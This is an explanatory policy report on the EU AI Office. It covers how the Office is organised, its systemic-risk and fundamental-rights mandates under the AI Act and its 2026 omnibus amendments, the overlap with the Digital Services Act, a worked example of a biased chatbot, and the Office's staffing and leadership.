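# The EU AI Office and its two mandates, systemic risk and fundamental rights

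## What is the AI Office, and what are its two tasks?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that carries out the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The Commission is the EU's executive, which proposes laws and, in some fields, enforces them itself. The Act gives the Office two regulatory tasks. The first is to supervise general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of work and which companies build into many products. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Above all, the Office must watch the most capable models for "systemic risk", roughly harm that can spread at scale. The second task is to help apply the parts of the Act that protect fundamental rights, meaning the rights in the EU Charter, such as privacy, non-discrimination, free expression and a fair trial.

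### Where the Office sits

The Commission splits its work among departments called directorates-general, which are divided into directorates and then units. The AI Office is a directorate in DG CONNECT, the directorate-general for digital policy. DG CONNECT also enforces the EU's rules for online platforms and digital markets, according to its page, *Communications Networks, Content and Technology*.

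The Office is therefore not an independent EU agency, which would have its own legal personality and budget. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* makes it subject to DG CONNECT's annual management plan and the Commission's internal procedures. Its officials come from posts that DG CONNECT already had, and its running costs come out of an existing spending programme, Digital Europe. A footnote specifies that it is not a "European Office" in the sense of the EU's financial rules. As a result, the Office investigates and prepares cases, but the Commission makes the formal decisions.

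The decision founding the Office took effect on 21 February 2024, more than five months before the AI Act itself. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states had reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, and the Commission wanted preparations to start at once. The Office began work in June. Euronews (2024) reported that the new structure would apply from 16 June and described it as a restructuring of an existing Commission unit. In *EU AI Office*, CAIDP Europe, a civil society group that works on AI policy, compared the old and new organisation charts and found that the directorate for "AI and Digital Industry", known inside the Commission as CNECT A, had changed only slightly. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) still uses the old label, offering posts in "Directorate CNECT A – AI Office".

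### The units, and a third task

The Commission announced five units on 29 May 2024. Its press release, *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*, assigns the work as follows:

- Regulation and Compliance works with the member states so that they apply the Act in the same way. It also contributes to investigations and administers sanctions.
- AI Safety identifies systemic risks in very capable general-purpose models, looks for ways to reduce them and develops tests.
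- Excellence in AI and Robotics funds research and development.
- AI for Societal Good runs international projects in fields such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis.
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination tracks investment, encourages businesses to take up AI and supports "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can try out new systems under supervision.

Within a year the Office had a sixth unit, AI in Health and Life Science, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. Two advisers work outside the units: a lead scientific adviser, who focuses mainly on the quality of model evaluations, and an adviser for international affairs. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the directorate had about 140 staff in June 2026, 40 of them in AI safety.

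The European Commission's *European AI Office*, the Office's own web page, lists one unit for safety, one for compliance and four that mostly promote AI. None has fundamental rights in its name. Rights work presumably falls to the Regulation and Compliance unit, which looks after the Act as a whole. An organisation chart is weak evidence, since someone in a compliance unit can work on discrimination full time. But the gap drew criticism from the start. CAIDP Europe regretted that the Office's first public webinar, which dealt with risk assessment, had so little discussion of fundamental rights. The group also pointed out that the Commission had not yet clarified the role of DG JUST, its department in charge of those rights.

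The founding decision also puts more emphasis on systemic risk. Its list of tasks begins with tools for evaluating general-purpose models, especially very large ones with systemic risks, and includes monitoring those models and investigating their providers. For prohibited practices and high-risk systems, where most of the Act's rights protections lie, the Office's job is to *support* implementation by others. The words "fundamental rights" appear in the preamble but in none of the nine articles. That omission matters less than the difference between investigating and supporting, because a ban on social scoring protects rights whether or not anyone uses the phrase.

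Promoting innovation amounts to a third task and is a large part of the Office's work. The founding decision requires the Office to support the faster development and use of trustworthy AI and to contribute to Europe's competitiveness and growth. According to data.europa.eu, the Office coordinates the AI Continent Action Plan, which includes 13 "AI Factories" to supply computing power, up to five larger "gigafactories", and an instrument meant to mobilise €20 billion for them. The plan also aims to reduce regulatory burdens, although the directorate coordinating it enforces the AI Act. This combination of roles complicates any comparison of the Office's two regulatory tasks, because where rights work looks thin, staff and attention may have gone to industrial policy rather than to systemic risk.

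### The layers of the AI Act

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is trained on data, and a system is a product that someone builds with a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's official overview of the law, *AI Act*, sorts systems into four levels of risk. Most systems pose little or no risk, and those who make or use them have few or no obligations under the Act. The rules for systems mainly cover the riskier ones, and general-purpose models have separate rules.

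**Prohibited practices** are uses of AI that the Act bans. There are nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images from the internet to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The AI omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, added the ninth, which covers systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

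**High-risk systems** are legal only under certain conditions. They are used where an error or bias can seriously harm someone's health, safety or rights, such as in sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan or assisting in surgery. Duties fall on the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, and on the deployer, who uses it in its own work. The omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

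**Transparency duties** are lighter. A chatbot must disclose that it is a machine, and deepfakes must carry a label. These rules began to apply on 2 August 2026.

**General-purpose models** form the last layer. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers of the most advanced models must also address certain dangers. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists these as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

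The Office enforces this last layer directly, but shares enforcement of the bans and the transparency duties with other authorities. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Office oversees systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, along with systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee nearly everything else, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent watchdog, covers the EU's own institutions.

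### An attacker's helper and a biased hiring tool

Suppose a company releases a general-purpose model that can find unknown flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. Most customers use it for ordinary programming, but anyone with access can use it to attack a hospital or a bank. The danger comes from the model's capability, which is present in every product built on it, so it makes sense for a regulator to deal with the company that trained it. Under its systemic-risk mandate, the Office can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations and demand corrective steps. Such models already exist. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter of November 2026 in which three organisations and their allies warned EU leaders that the latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, had acquired dangerous capabilities for cyberattacks. The newsletter also reports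 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents.

Suppose an employer buys CV-ranking software that marks women down because it learned from the firm's past hires, most of them men. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection. The European Commission's overview notes that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether it put someone at an unfair disadvantage. The harm falls on one applicant after another, and because it depends heavily on how the employer uses the ranking, a regulator that looked only at the developer would miss much of it.

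For this reason the Act also requires some deployers, including public bodies, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. National authorities will do most of the enforcement. Under its fundamental-rights mandate, the Office supplies the common tools. In November 2026 it published a draft questionnaire for these assessments, to which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* presents the draft for comment.

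Real cases will mix the two tasks more than these examples do. Providers of the most advanced models must address threats to fundamental rights as well as dangers such as cyberattacks. A hiring tool may also run on a general-purpose model, a combination that the founding decision singles out for attention. If that model is biased, the bias can affect hiring at thousands of employers at once, and the discrimination starts to look like a systemic risk.

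### Why the pairing is unusual

Largely separate research communities have studied these two kinds of harm. AI safety researchers work on dangerous capabilities, loss of control and whether a model does what its developers intend. AI ethics researchers work on bias, accountability and the effects of systems already in use. Many of them think that talk of catastrophe draws money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Some safety researchers reply that calls for "justice" are hard to turn into anything an engineer can build.

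Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the two fields are. They gathered 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, sorted papers and authors by keyword, and mapped their co-authorships. By their count, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. That figure probably overstates the split, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had matched keywords from both the safety and ethics lists. Another of their measures shows a more modest gap, with 16.9% of safety–ethics author pairs within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

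Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked instead at what the papers discuss. They had a language model score some 3,500 papers on how far each engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. They classed 95.4% as "disengaged", but this figure, too, is easy to misread, because it includes papers that simply never mention the other field. A paper on bias in credit scoring, for example, may have had no reason to discuss AI safety. Still, only 59 papers were attempts to work through the disagreements and find common problems, which they call "critical bridging". Another 72 showed "compartmentalized coexistence", in which each side pursues its own agenda and acknowledges the other mostly in words.

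The AI Office needs experts in both systemic risk and fundamental rights to carry out its two mandates. The European Commission's July 2026 call for staff covered both the Regulation and Compliance unit and the AI Safety unit. One profile is for specialists in particular risks, ranging from loss of control and weapons of mass destruction to fundamental rights. Another is for social scientists who can design surveys and experiments on AI's effects on society.

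Although one office holds both mandates, its work on them can be blended or separated. The mandates are *blended* when the same people, assessments and rules serve both. For example, the team that tests a model for hacking skills also tests it for discrimination, and the provider covers both in one risk assessment. They are *separated* when each mandate has its own people, rules and timetable. These terms are similar to critical bridging and compartmentalized coexistence, but they describe an organisation rather than a literature. Neither term implies good or bad work, since two separate teams can both do excellent work, and a blended assessment can mention rights briefly and cover cyberattacks at length.

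Evidence on the question can come from five sources. The first is the law, which may define the two kinds of harm as one duty or as two. The second is the staff, including their backgrounds and the units they work in. The third is the choice of outside advisers, because the Commission decides what counts as relevant expertise when it selects them. The fourth is the code of practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that model providers can follow to show that they meet the Act, which shows how much work on rights a provider must do. The fifth is enforcement, including the cases the Office has opened, the questions it has asked companies, and the dates from which it may act.

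## Does the law make systemic risk and fundamental rights one task or two?

Systemic risk and fundamental rights are one task for the most advanced general-purpose models, because the AI Act counts harm to fundamental rights as a form of systemic risk and the AI Office enforces a single set of duties. For AI systems, protecting fundamental rights is a separate task. The Act does this through bans, conditions on high-risk uses and assessments by deployers, and national authorities do most of the enforcing. In July 2026 the AI omnibus also gave the Office exclusive charge of some of these systems. The Office therefore now handles both tasks for a company such as OpenAI, which builds both a model and the chatbot that runs on it.

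### What counts as a systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk in one sentence, which the Digital Omnibus on AI did not change. The wording now in force is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

The definition of systemic risk begins by limiting the term to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A model has such capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models on record, according to the annotated text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This standard rises as models improve, so a model that was among the most advanced in 2024 may not meet it today.

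The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, which is an odd requirement for a threat to privacy. The phrase probably comes from the Act's legal basis, a treaty article on the single market. The requirement may be easy to meet, since under the definition the impact can come from the models' reach or from their actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights ...". Fundamental rights have the same standing in this list as public security, and because foreseeable effects count, the Office can act before the harm happens.

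The sentence ends with the condition that the risk can propagate at scale across the value chain, meaning from the model into the products that other companies build with it.

A provider therefore cannot leave discrimination or privacy to others. Recital 110, the passage of the Act's preamble on systemic risk, supports this reading. It mentions harmful bias, discrimination and damage to privacy as well as chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. Recitals are not binding, but EU courts use them to interpret the articles.

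The word "specific" is mainly what narrows the definition. The condition about spread is easy to meet, since a bias in a model can turn up in every product that uses it. On a strict reading, though, discrimination is not specific to advanced capabilities, because simple credit-scoring formulas discriminate too. By contrast, only a very capable model can help an amateur design a pathogen. "Fundamental rights" would then cover only violations that need a frontier model, such as automated surveillance of a whole population or manipulation fitted to each individual.

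On a looser reading, a risk is specific to advanced capabilities if they make it substantially worse. For example, people take legal and medical advice from a chatbot because it is good at giving such advice, and a capable model can infer someone's ethnicity from a name or a turn of phrase. The looser reading fits Recital 110 better, since bias would hardly belong in that passage otherwise. Until a court rules on the meaning of "specific", the Office decides which reading to use, as do, in practice, the people who wrote the code of practice and its list of risks.

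### Which models qualify, and what their providers must do

Under Article 51, the extra duties apply to models with high-impact capabilities. Because these capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or elementary calculations. A provider whose model exceeds this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold, and the Act's preamble calls for thresholds and benchmarks that strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and risk.

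Training compute roughly indicates how well a model writes code or solves chemistry problems, but it is a poor guide to whether the model treats people equally. A model well below the compute threshold can be just as biased as one above it.

The Commission may also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the Office. For this it uses the seven criteria in Annex XIII:

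- the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model)
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of computation
- the kinds of input and output
- results on benchmarks, including the model's autonomy and its access to tools
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

None of these concerns rights. Reach and user numbers could still allow a designation on rights grounds, because Article 51 covers models whose capabilities or *impact* are equivalent to those of frontier models. If the Commission wanted to designate a mediocre but very popular model because it discriminates, it would rely on impact. The provider would presumably reply that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which a mediocre model lacks.

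Once a model qualifies, Article 55 places four duties on its provider:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- to assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources
- to track serious incidents and report them to the Office without undue delay
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

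Only the cybersecurity duty concerns a particular kind of danger. The duties to test and assess apply to systemic risk as a whole, so they cover rights to the extent that the definition of systemic risk does. The duty to report serious incidents also extends to fundamental rights, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU law that protects them. Unlawful discrimination can therefore be reportable, as can a death or the collapse of a power grid.

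The Commission, rather than national authorities, has exclusive competence over models and exercises it through the Office. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, lists the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026: the Office can request documents, evaluate models, order corrections, have a model taken off the market and impose fines.

### How the Act protects rights in AI systems

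Most of the Act's rights protection has nothing to do with model capabilities. It starts from what someone uses a system for.

The strictest rules are the bans in Article 5. Besides social scoring, emotion recognition at work and the scraping of faces, the European Commission lists harmful manipulation, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, predictions that an individual will commit a crime, the use of biometric data to sort people and deduce certain protected characteristics, and live biometric identification by police in public places. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale obey the law, enforce these bans except where the Office has taken over. Breaches carry the Act's highest fines. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* puts the maximum at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a prohibited practice, compared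 with €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those by model providers.

The newest ban shows how close the two tasks can come. The final text of the omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), prohibits systems whose purpose is to make realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also prohibits systems with other purposes if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make such material.

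The preamble's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the system to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. AI companies use the same methods to stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent. The ban protects dignity and privacy, but an authority needs people who understand jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) to judge whether a provider has complied.

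The Act also sets duties for providers of high-risk systems. Annex III lists the sensitive areas of use, which include hiring, exams, loans, policing, migration and the courts. A provider must manage known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must also look for bias in its data that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and correct it. Article 55 contains no such explicit duty for models.

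The omnibus leaves this difference in place. Its new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. It extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems and of models, but states that for them the permission creates no obligation. A company that trains a general-purpose model may therefore now use data on ethnicity to check whether the model disadvantages a minority, but whether it must check depends on how one reads "specific" in Article 3(65).

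Article 27 requires only some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. It applies to public bodies, to private firms that provide public services, and to anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A private employer with a biased CV-ranking tool is normally exempt, although the tool is high-risk. The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm could follow, who will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results.

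The Office's role is to write the questionnaire. The omnibus adds that deployers may refer to, or copy from, the data protection assessment that EU privacy law already requires. This saves work, but that assessment starts from the handling of personal data and may contain little about, for example, unequal treatment of housing benefit applicants. Deployers may also rely on an existing assessment by the system's provider. Article 27 does not link its assessment to the one that a *model's* provider carries out under Article 55, though both may concern the same bias.

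Article 77 gives a role to national bodies that enforce rights under other laws, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. They cannot fine anyone under the AI Act, but they can obtain documents. In the original version, they could request documentation about the high-risk uses in Annex III and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. The omnibus drops the reference to Annex III, which seems to widen the power to any information held under the Act. But requests now go to the market surveillance authority, which must provide access without undue delay and get the documents from the company if necessary. The authority and the rights bodies must cooperate closely, and the rights bodies keep any powers other laws give them to approach companies directly.

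It is hard to tell whether this leaves them better off. An equality body can no longer go directly to the company when its national authority is slow or understaffed. The new wording also doesn't clearly cover model providers' risk assessments, because market surveillance authorities supervise systems rather than models. A body investigating discrimination by a chatbot might see the chatbot's documentation but not the developer's tests of the underlying model.

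### Different starting dates

The omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for models. Model providers have had duties since August 2025, and the Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The omnibus moved the start of the high-risk rules for Annex III uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and delayed those for systems built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028.

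Article 27 is in the postponed part of the Act, so impact assessments are also not required until December 2027. Rights bodies have had access to documentation under Article 77 since August 2026, but they have little to request as long as nobody has to draw up the documentation for high-risk systems.

In the preamble, the European Union attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. These practical reasons do not imply that legislators cared less about rights than about systemic risk. The delay has not satisfied critics of the high-risk rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only gave the EU more time.

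A high-risk system put on the market before the rules start is also exempt until its design changes significantly. The preamble specifies that one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. An employer could therefore buy a CV-ranking tool in 2029 that is exempt from the high-risk rules because the first copy went on sale in November 2027. Public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030, but private firms can keep it indefinitely. By contrast, providers of general-purpose models put on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027 even if they change nothing.

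### Which systems the Office supervises itself

Before the omnibus, the Office already had competence over AI systems whose provider also made the model. The new Article 75 makes that competence exclusive and extends it to systems whose model comes from another company in the same group. It also adds AI systems inside very large platforms and search engines, whoever made the model, and any AI system that is itself such a service.

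For systems built on a group's own model there are exceptions, which leave national authorities in charge of:

- systems related to regulated products, such as medical devices
- safety components of critical infrastructure
- certain systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide themselves
- systems for the administration of justice

The Office's competence is also limited to providers and to deployers that are themselves the provider or belong to the same group. If a city council uses a chatbot to handle benefit claims, the Office may supervise the company behind the chatbot while a national authority supervises the council. This division makes some sense because the council is in one country and the chatbot may be in all 27. But bias often arises from the combination of a product and how someone uses it, and each authority would supervise only one of these.

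Within its field, the Office can order access to a system and explanations of how it works, enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms. It can make a company's promises legally binding, impose fines, and add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. It can also recover its enforcement costs from companies that broke the rules. When a national authority asks it to take up a case, it must announce within four months whether it will, and give reasons if it refuses.

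The Commission has drafted an implementing regulation with procedural rules for these cases, covering access to the case file and limitation periods, which the omnibus sets at five years. The Future of Life Institute, known for its work on extreme risks from AI, broadly supports the draft in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). It recommends better protection for third parties who give the Commission information, and equal treatment of the parties on time limits. Protecting informants would help with both tasks, but perhaps most in discrimination cases, where the evidence may have to come from employees or people a system treated badly.

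The draft covers only AI systems. Proceedings against model providers have a separate legal basis in Article 101. If a company's chatbot discriminated because of its model, the Office might therefore open two cases against the company, one about the system and one about the model. It could probably use the same evidence in both, since the omnibus limits the use of information collected about systems to the purposes of the AI Act, which include supervising models.

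Everything else depends on national authorities, and many countries have been slow to set them up. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to notify the Commission of their single contact point. Only eight had done so by March 2026, as 高 reports from a briefing by the European Parliament's think tank.

### The other "systemic risk"

The Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms and search engines, has its own concept of systemic risk. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks every year and reduce them. Article 34 sorts these risks into four groups: illegal content; negative effects on fundamental rights; effects on elections, public debate and public security; and effects on public health, minors, gender-based violence and people's well-being. The fundamental rights it names include non-discrimination, privacy, free expression and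 children's rights.

This list is not limited to risks that arise from capabilities. *AI Act and DSA*, a paper on the website ai-regulation.com, describes the contrast as one between a model's intrinsic capabilities and a platform's operating environment. A crude recommendation algorithm can pose a systemic risk under the Digital Services Act if enough people use it. But the paper notes that the Act does not fully address misaligned models or models that help with harmful activities. It also warns that unclear boundaries between the two laws lead companies to assess too much, at high cost.

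Rights can also be affected both by a risk and by the steps taken to reduce it. Tech Policy Press, a website on technology and democracy, notes that the platform law's duty to reduce systemic risks has worried the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, and it advises free-speech advocates to watch the equivalent duty in the AI Act. A cautious company can make its model refuse every question about a contentious subject. That may lower one risk but also restrict lawful speech, and a regulator that treated rights as merely one more source of risk could miss the restriction.

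The two laws overlapped in practice on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. This was the first such designation of an AI chatbot, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional obligations, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

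The scope of ChatGPT's designation is disputed. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Politico, describes it as so narrow that most actual conversations fall outside the law. A request for the names of candidates in a local election would be covered, but a conversation about whom to vote for would not. The alternative was to call ChatGPT a platform. That label gives legal protection to companies that host other people's content, and it would have implied that a model's answers are someone else's content.

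Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, read the law more broadly. They accept that the 159.1 million people who use ChatGPT's search function in the EU are only part of its audience. But Article 34 of the DSA requires a company to assess its service together with "related systems", and they see a case for treating the chat function as one of these. They argue that even if the chat function doesn't qualify, the assessment must cover how the model selects, ranks and cites sources. Designation also gives vetted researchers a right to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and the AI Act has no similar right for models.

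Different teams inside DG CONNECT enforce the platform law and the AI Act, and the omnibus tries to coordinate them. When an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, the assessments and audits under the platform law are the "first point of entry", and the platform team *may* ask the AI Office for its opinion. The two teams should exchange views regularly and take account of each other's fines, but the omnibus does not require them to use the same list of risks or the same scale of severity. It also restricts what they can share, because they may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, and a company under investigation has little reason to do so.

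### One biased chatbot

Suppose a company trains a model using more than 10^25 operations and offers it to the public as a chatbot. People ask it about symptoms, rent disputes and benefits. When a user's name or phrasing suggests that they belong to an ethnic minority, the chatbot gives vaguer legal advice, recommends a doctor less often and omits benefits the user is entitled to. No single answer looks outrageous, and the pattern appears only in a comparison of thousands of conversations.

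| Route | When it applies | Who acts | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | The bias is in the model, can spread to other products and is specific to advanced capabilities | AI Office | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Prohibited practice | Rarely, for example if a voice version classifies speakers by race | AI Office for the company's own chatbot, otherwise mostly national authorities | February 2025 |
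| High-risk system | Someone provides or uses the chatbot for a purpose in Annex III | AI Office for the company's own system, national authorities for other providers and most deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| Digital Services Act | The Commission has designated the service | The Commission's platform team | January 2027 for ChatGPT |

Whether this is a systemic risk depends first on where the bias comes from. If it comes from the company's instructions to the chatbot, other products built on the model will not share it, and the condition about spread is not met. If it comes from training, every business that builds on the model may inherit it. The Office would then have to show that the risk is specific to advanced capabilities. Its best argument might be that the chatbot discriminates because it is good at guessing who is writing. The company would answer that much weaker models show the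 same bias. If the Office won, it could evaluate the model itself and order the company to fix it for all customers at once, which is not possible by any other route.

The bans in Article 5 are unlikely to help. One prohibits biometric sorting that infers someone's race. It could cover a voice assistant that classified its users this way, but it does not cover a chatbot that merely responds worse to certain names.

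The chatbot is not a high-risk system when it gives general advice, but it becomes one if a city council uses it to decide who receives housing benefit. The council can then legally become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. In that case, the original company must help, for instance by disclosing known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The council must also carry out an impact assessment. The national authority supervises the council, and an equality body can ask that authority for the file. If the company sells a version for benefit decisions, the Office supervises the company, and an equality body would apparently have to send its request there.

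Under the Digital Services Act, a company whose chatbot the Commission has designated must look for discrimination because the law names that risk, regardless of the chatbot's capabilities. For ChatGPT, the line between search and chat is hard to draw. A question about which benefits exist resembles a search, but a long exchange about whether to challenge an eviction may not be covered unless the Commission adopts the broad view of related systems. Vetted researchers could request the data they need to find a pattern of discrimination that an individual user could hardly detect.

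A user who suspected discrimination today could complain to the Office through its channel for reports about the systems it supervises. But the high-risk rules have not started, the bans probably do not apply, and the transparency rules only require disclosure that the chatbot is a machine. National courts and authorities would still apply general equality and data protection law. Within the AI Act, the systemic-risk duties are the only rules in force that could cover this bias before December 2027, and only if the Office adopts the looser reading of "specific".

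## Whom has the Office hired?

The Office's staff will in practice decide which reading of "specific" to use, and their backgrounds may affect whether they notice that a chatbot gives some users worse advice. The little that the Commission has disclosed suggests that the staff have more expertise in systemic risk, especially cybersecurity, than in fundamental rights. But the Commission has not published how many of the Office's roughly 145 employees are experts in discrimination, privacy or human-rights law.

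### How many people work there

In early 2024, Euronews reported that the Commission planned an office of about 100 people, with 80 brought in from elsewhere and 20 transferred from its own staff, without extra money from the EU's long-term budget. By the end of May the plan had grown to 140, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024), because the Commission now counted 60 existing staff instead of 20. The number of newcomers was still 80, so the larger plan added no new expertise from outside.

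Recruitment took longer than planned. An opinion piece in European Business Review from about the start of 2025 put the staff at around 85, including about 30 working on the AI Act's implementation. In May 2025, Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* reported a total of 100 staff and a Commission target of 140 by the end of the year. That autumn, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported more than 125 staff and plans to recruit another 35 by December. That would have brought the total to about 160, which the Office had still not reached in July 2026.

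The staff figures for 2026 differ but are mostly consistent. In May the European Commission's web page still said "more than 125", which was probably out of date, since Transformer had reported the same number months earlier. The Commission had updated the page to mention the political agreement of 7 May on the omnibus, but apparently had not updated the staff figure. In June Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI Safety unit, as Agence Europe reported.

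The most detailed count comes from a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), who said the Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July, including 34 in Regulation and Compliance and 38 in AI Safety. Two days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) had given 36 for the unit that evaluates models, presumably AI Safety. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave 71 for the two units together. In September the New York Times put AI Safety at about 40, as summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

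The AI Safety unit has between 36 and slightly more than 40 people. Rounding, departures or different ways of counting seconded officials could explain the difference. Confusing the unit with the whole Office is an easier mistake to make, since "36 people" in the unit and "145 staff" in the Office can both be correct.

Soares explains that the Commission had only proposed 38 extra posts, and that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Fortune (2026) was therefore wrong to describe 38 extra employees as joining just as enforcement began. If the Commission fills all the posts and they go to the two regulatory units, those units will grow from 72 people to about 110.

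Those 72 people make up half of the Office. The rest mostly fund research, promote AI and run international projects. The share working on the Act seems to have grown from roughly a third in early 2025, though that figure comes from an opinion piece that called the Office "massively understaffed". The 34 people in Regulation and Compliance work on the whole Act, including sanctions in cases about models, so they are not a fundamental rights team.

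Outside experts have called for far more staff, often for work on general-purpose models. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the two regulatory units alone. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Chloé Touzet of the AI risk organisation SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, so the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That makes sense if the main worry is a cyberattack, but it would leave less time for dealing with a popular but less capable chatbot that discriminates, or for helping national authorities deal with AI hiring tools.

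### The leadership and two empty posts

The Office's director is Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997 who was director for AI and digital industry before the Office existed. Her speaker page for the AI Week conference, *Lucilla Sioli*, still listed her as director in April 2026. Her first unit heads in 2024 included Cécile Huet for AI and robotics, Małgorzata Nikowska for innovation and policy coordination, and Martin Bailey for AI for societal good.

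Kilian Gross was Sioli's deputy and the first head of Regulation and Compliance. He and his team had drafted the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, according to EBRAINS's *Kilian Gross*, so he knew both the rules on models and the protections for rights. MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission chose him in November 2025 to run another directorate. He now oversees work on supercomputers, quantum technology and chips. The Commission's web page on the Office lists the units without naming their heads, so it is unclear who replaced him. This makes it harder to judge how the Office handles rights, because that work presumably belongs to his former unit.

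The two posts that most required scientific judgement stayed empty much longer. In June 2024 the Office had neither a head of AI Safety nor a lead scientific adviser, and Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) cited an internal source who did not expect an announcement until the summer. The Commission took 18 months to appoint the head of AI Safety and about two years to appoint the adviser.

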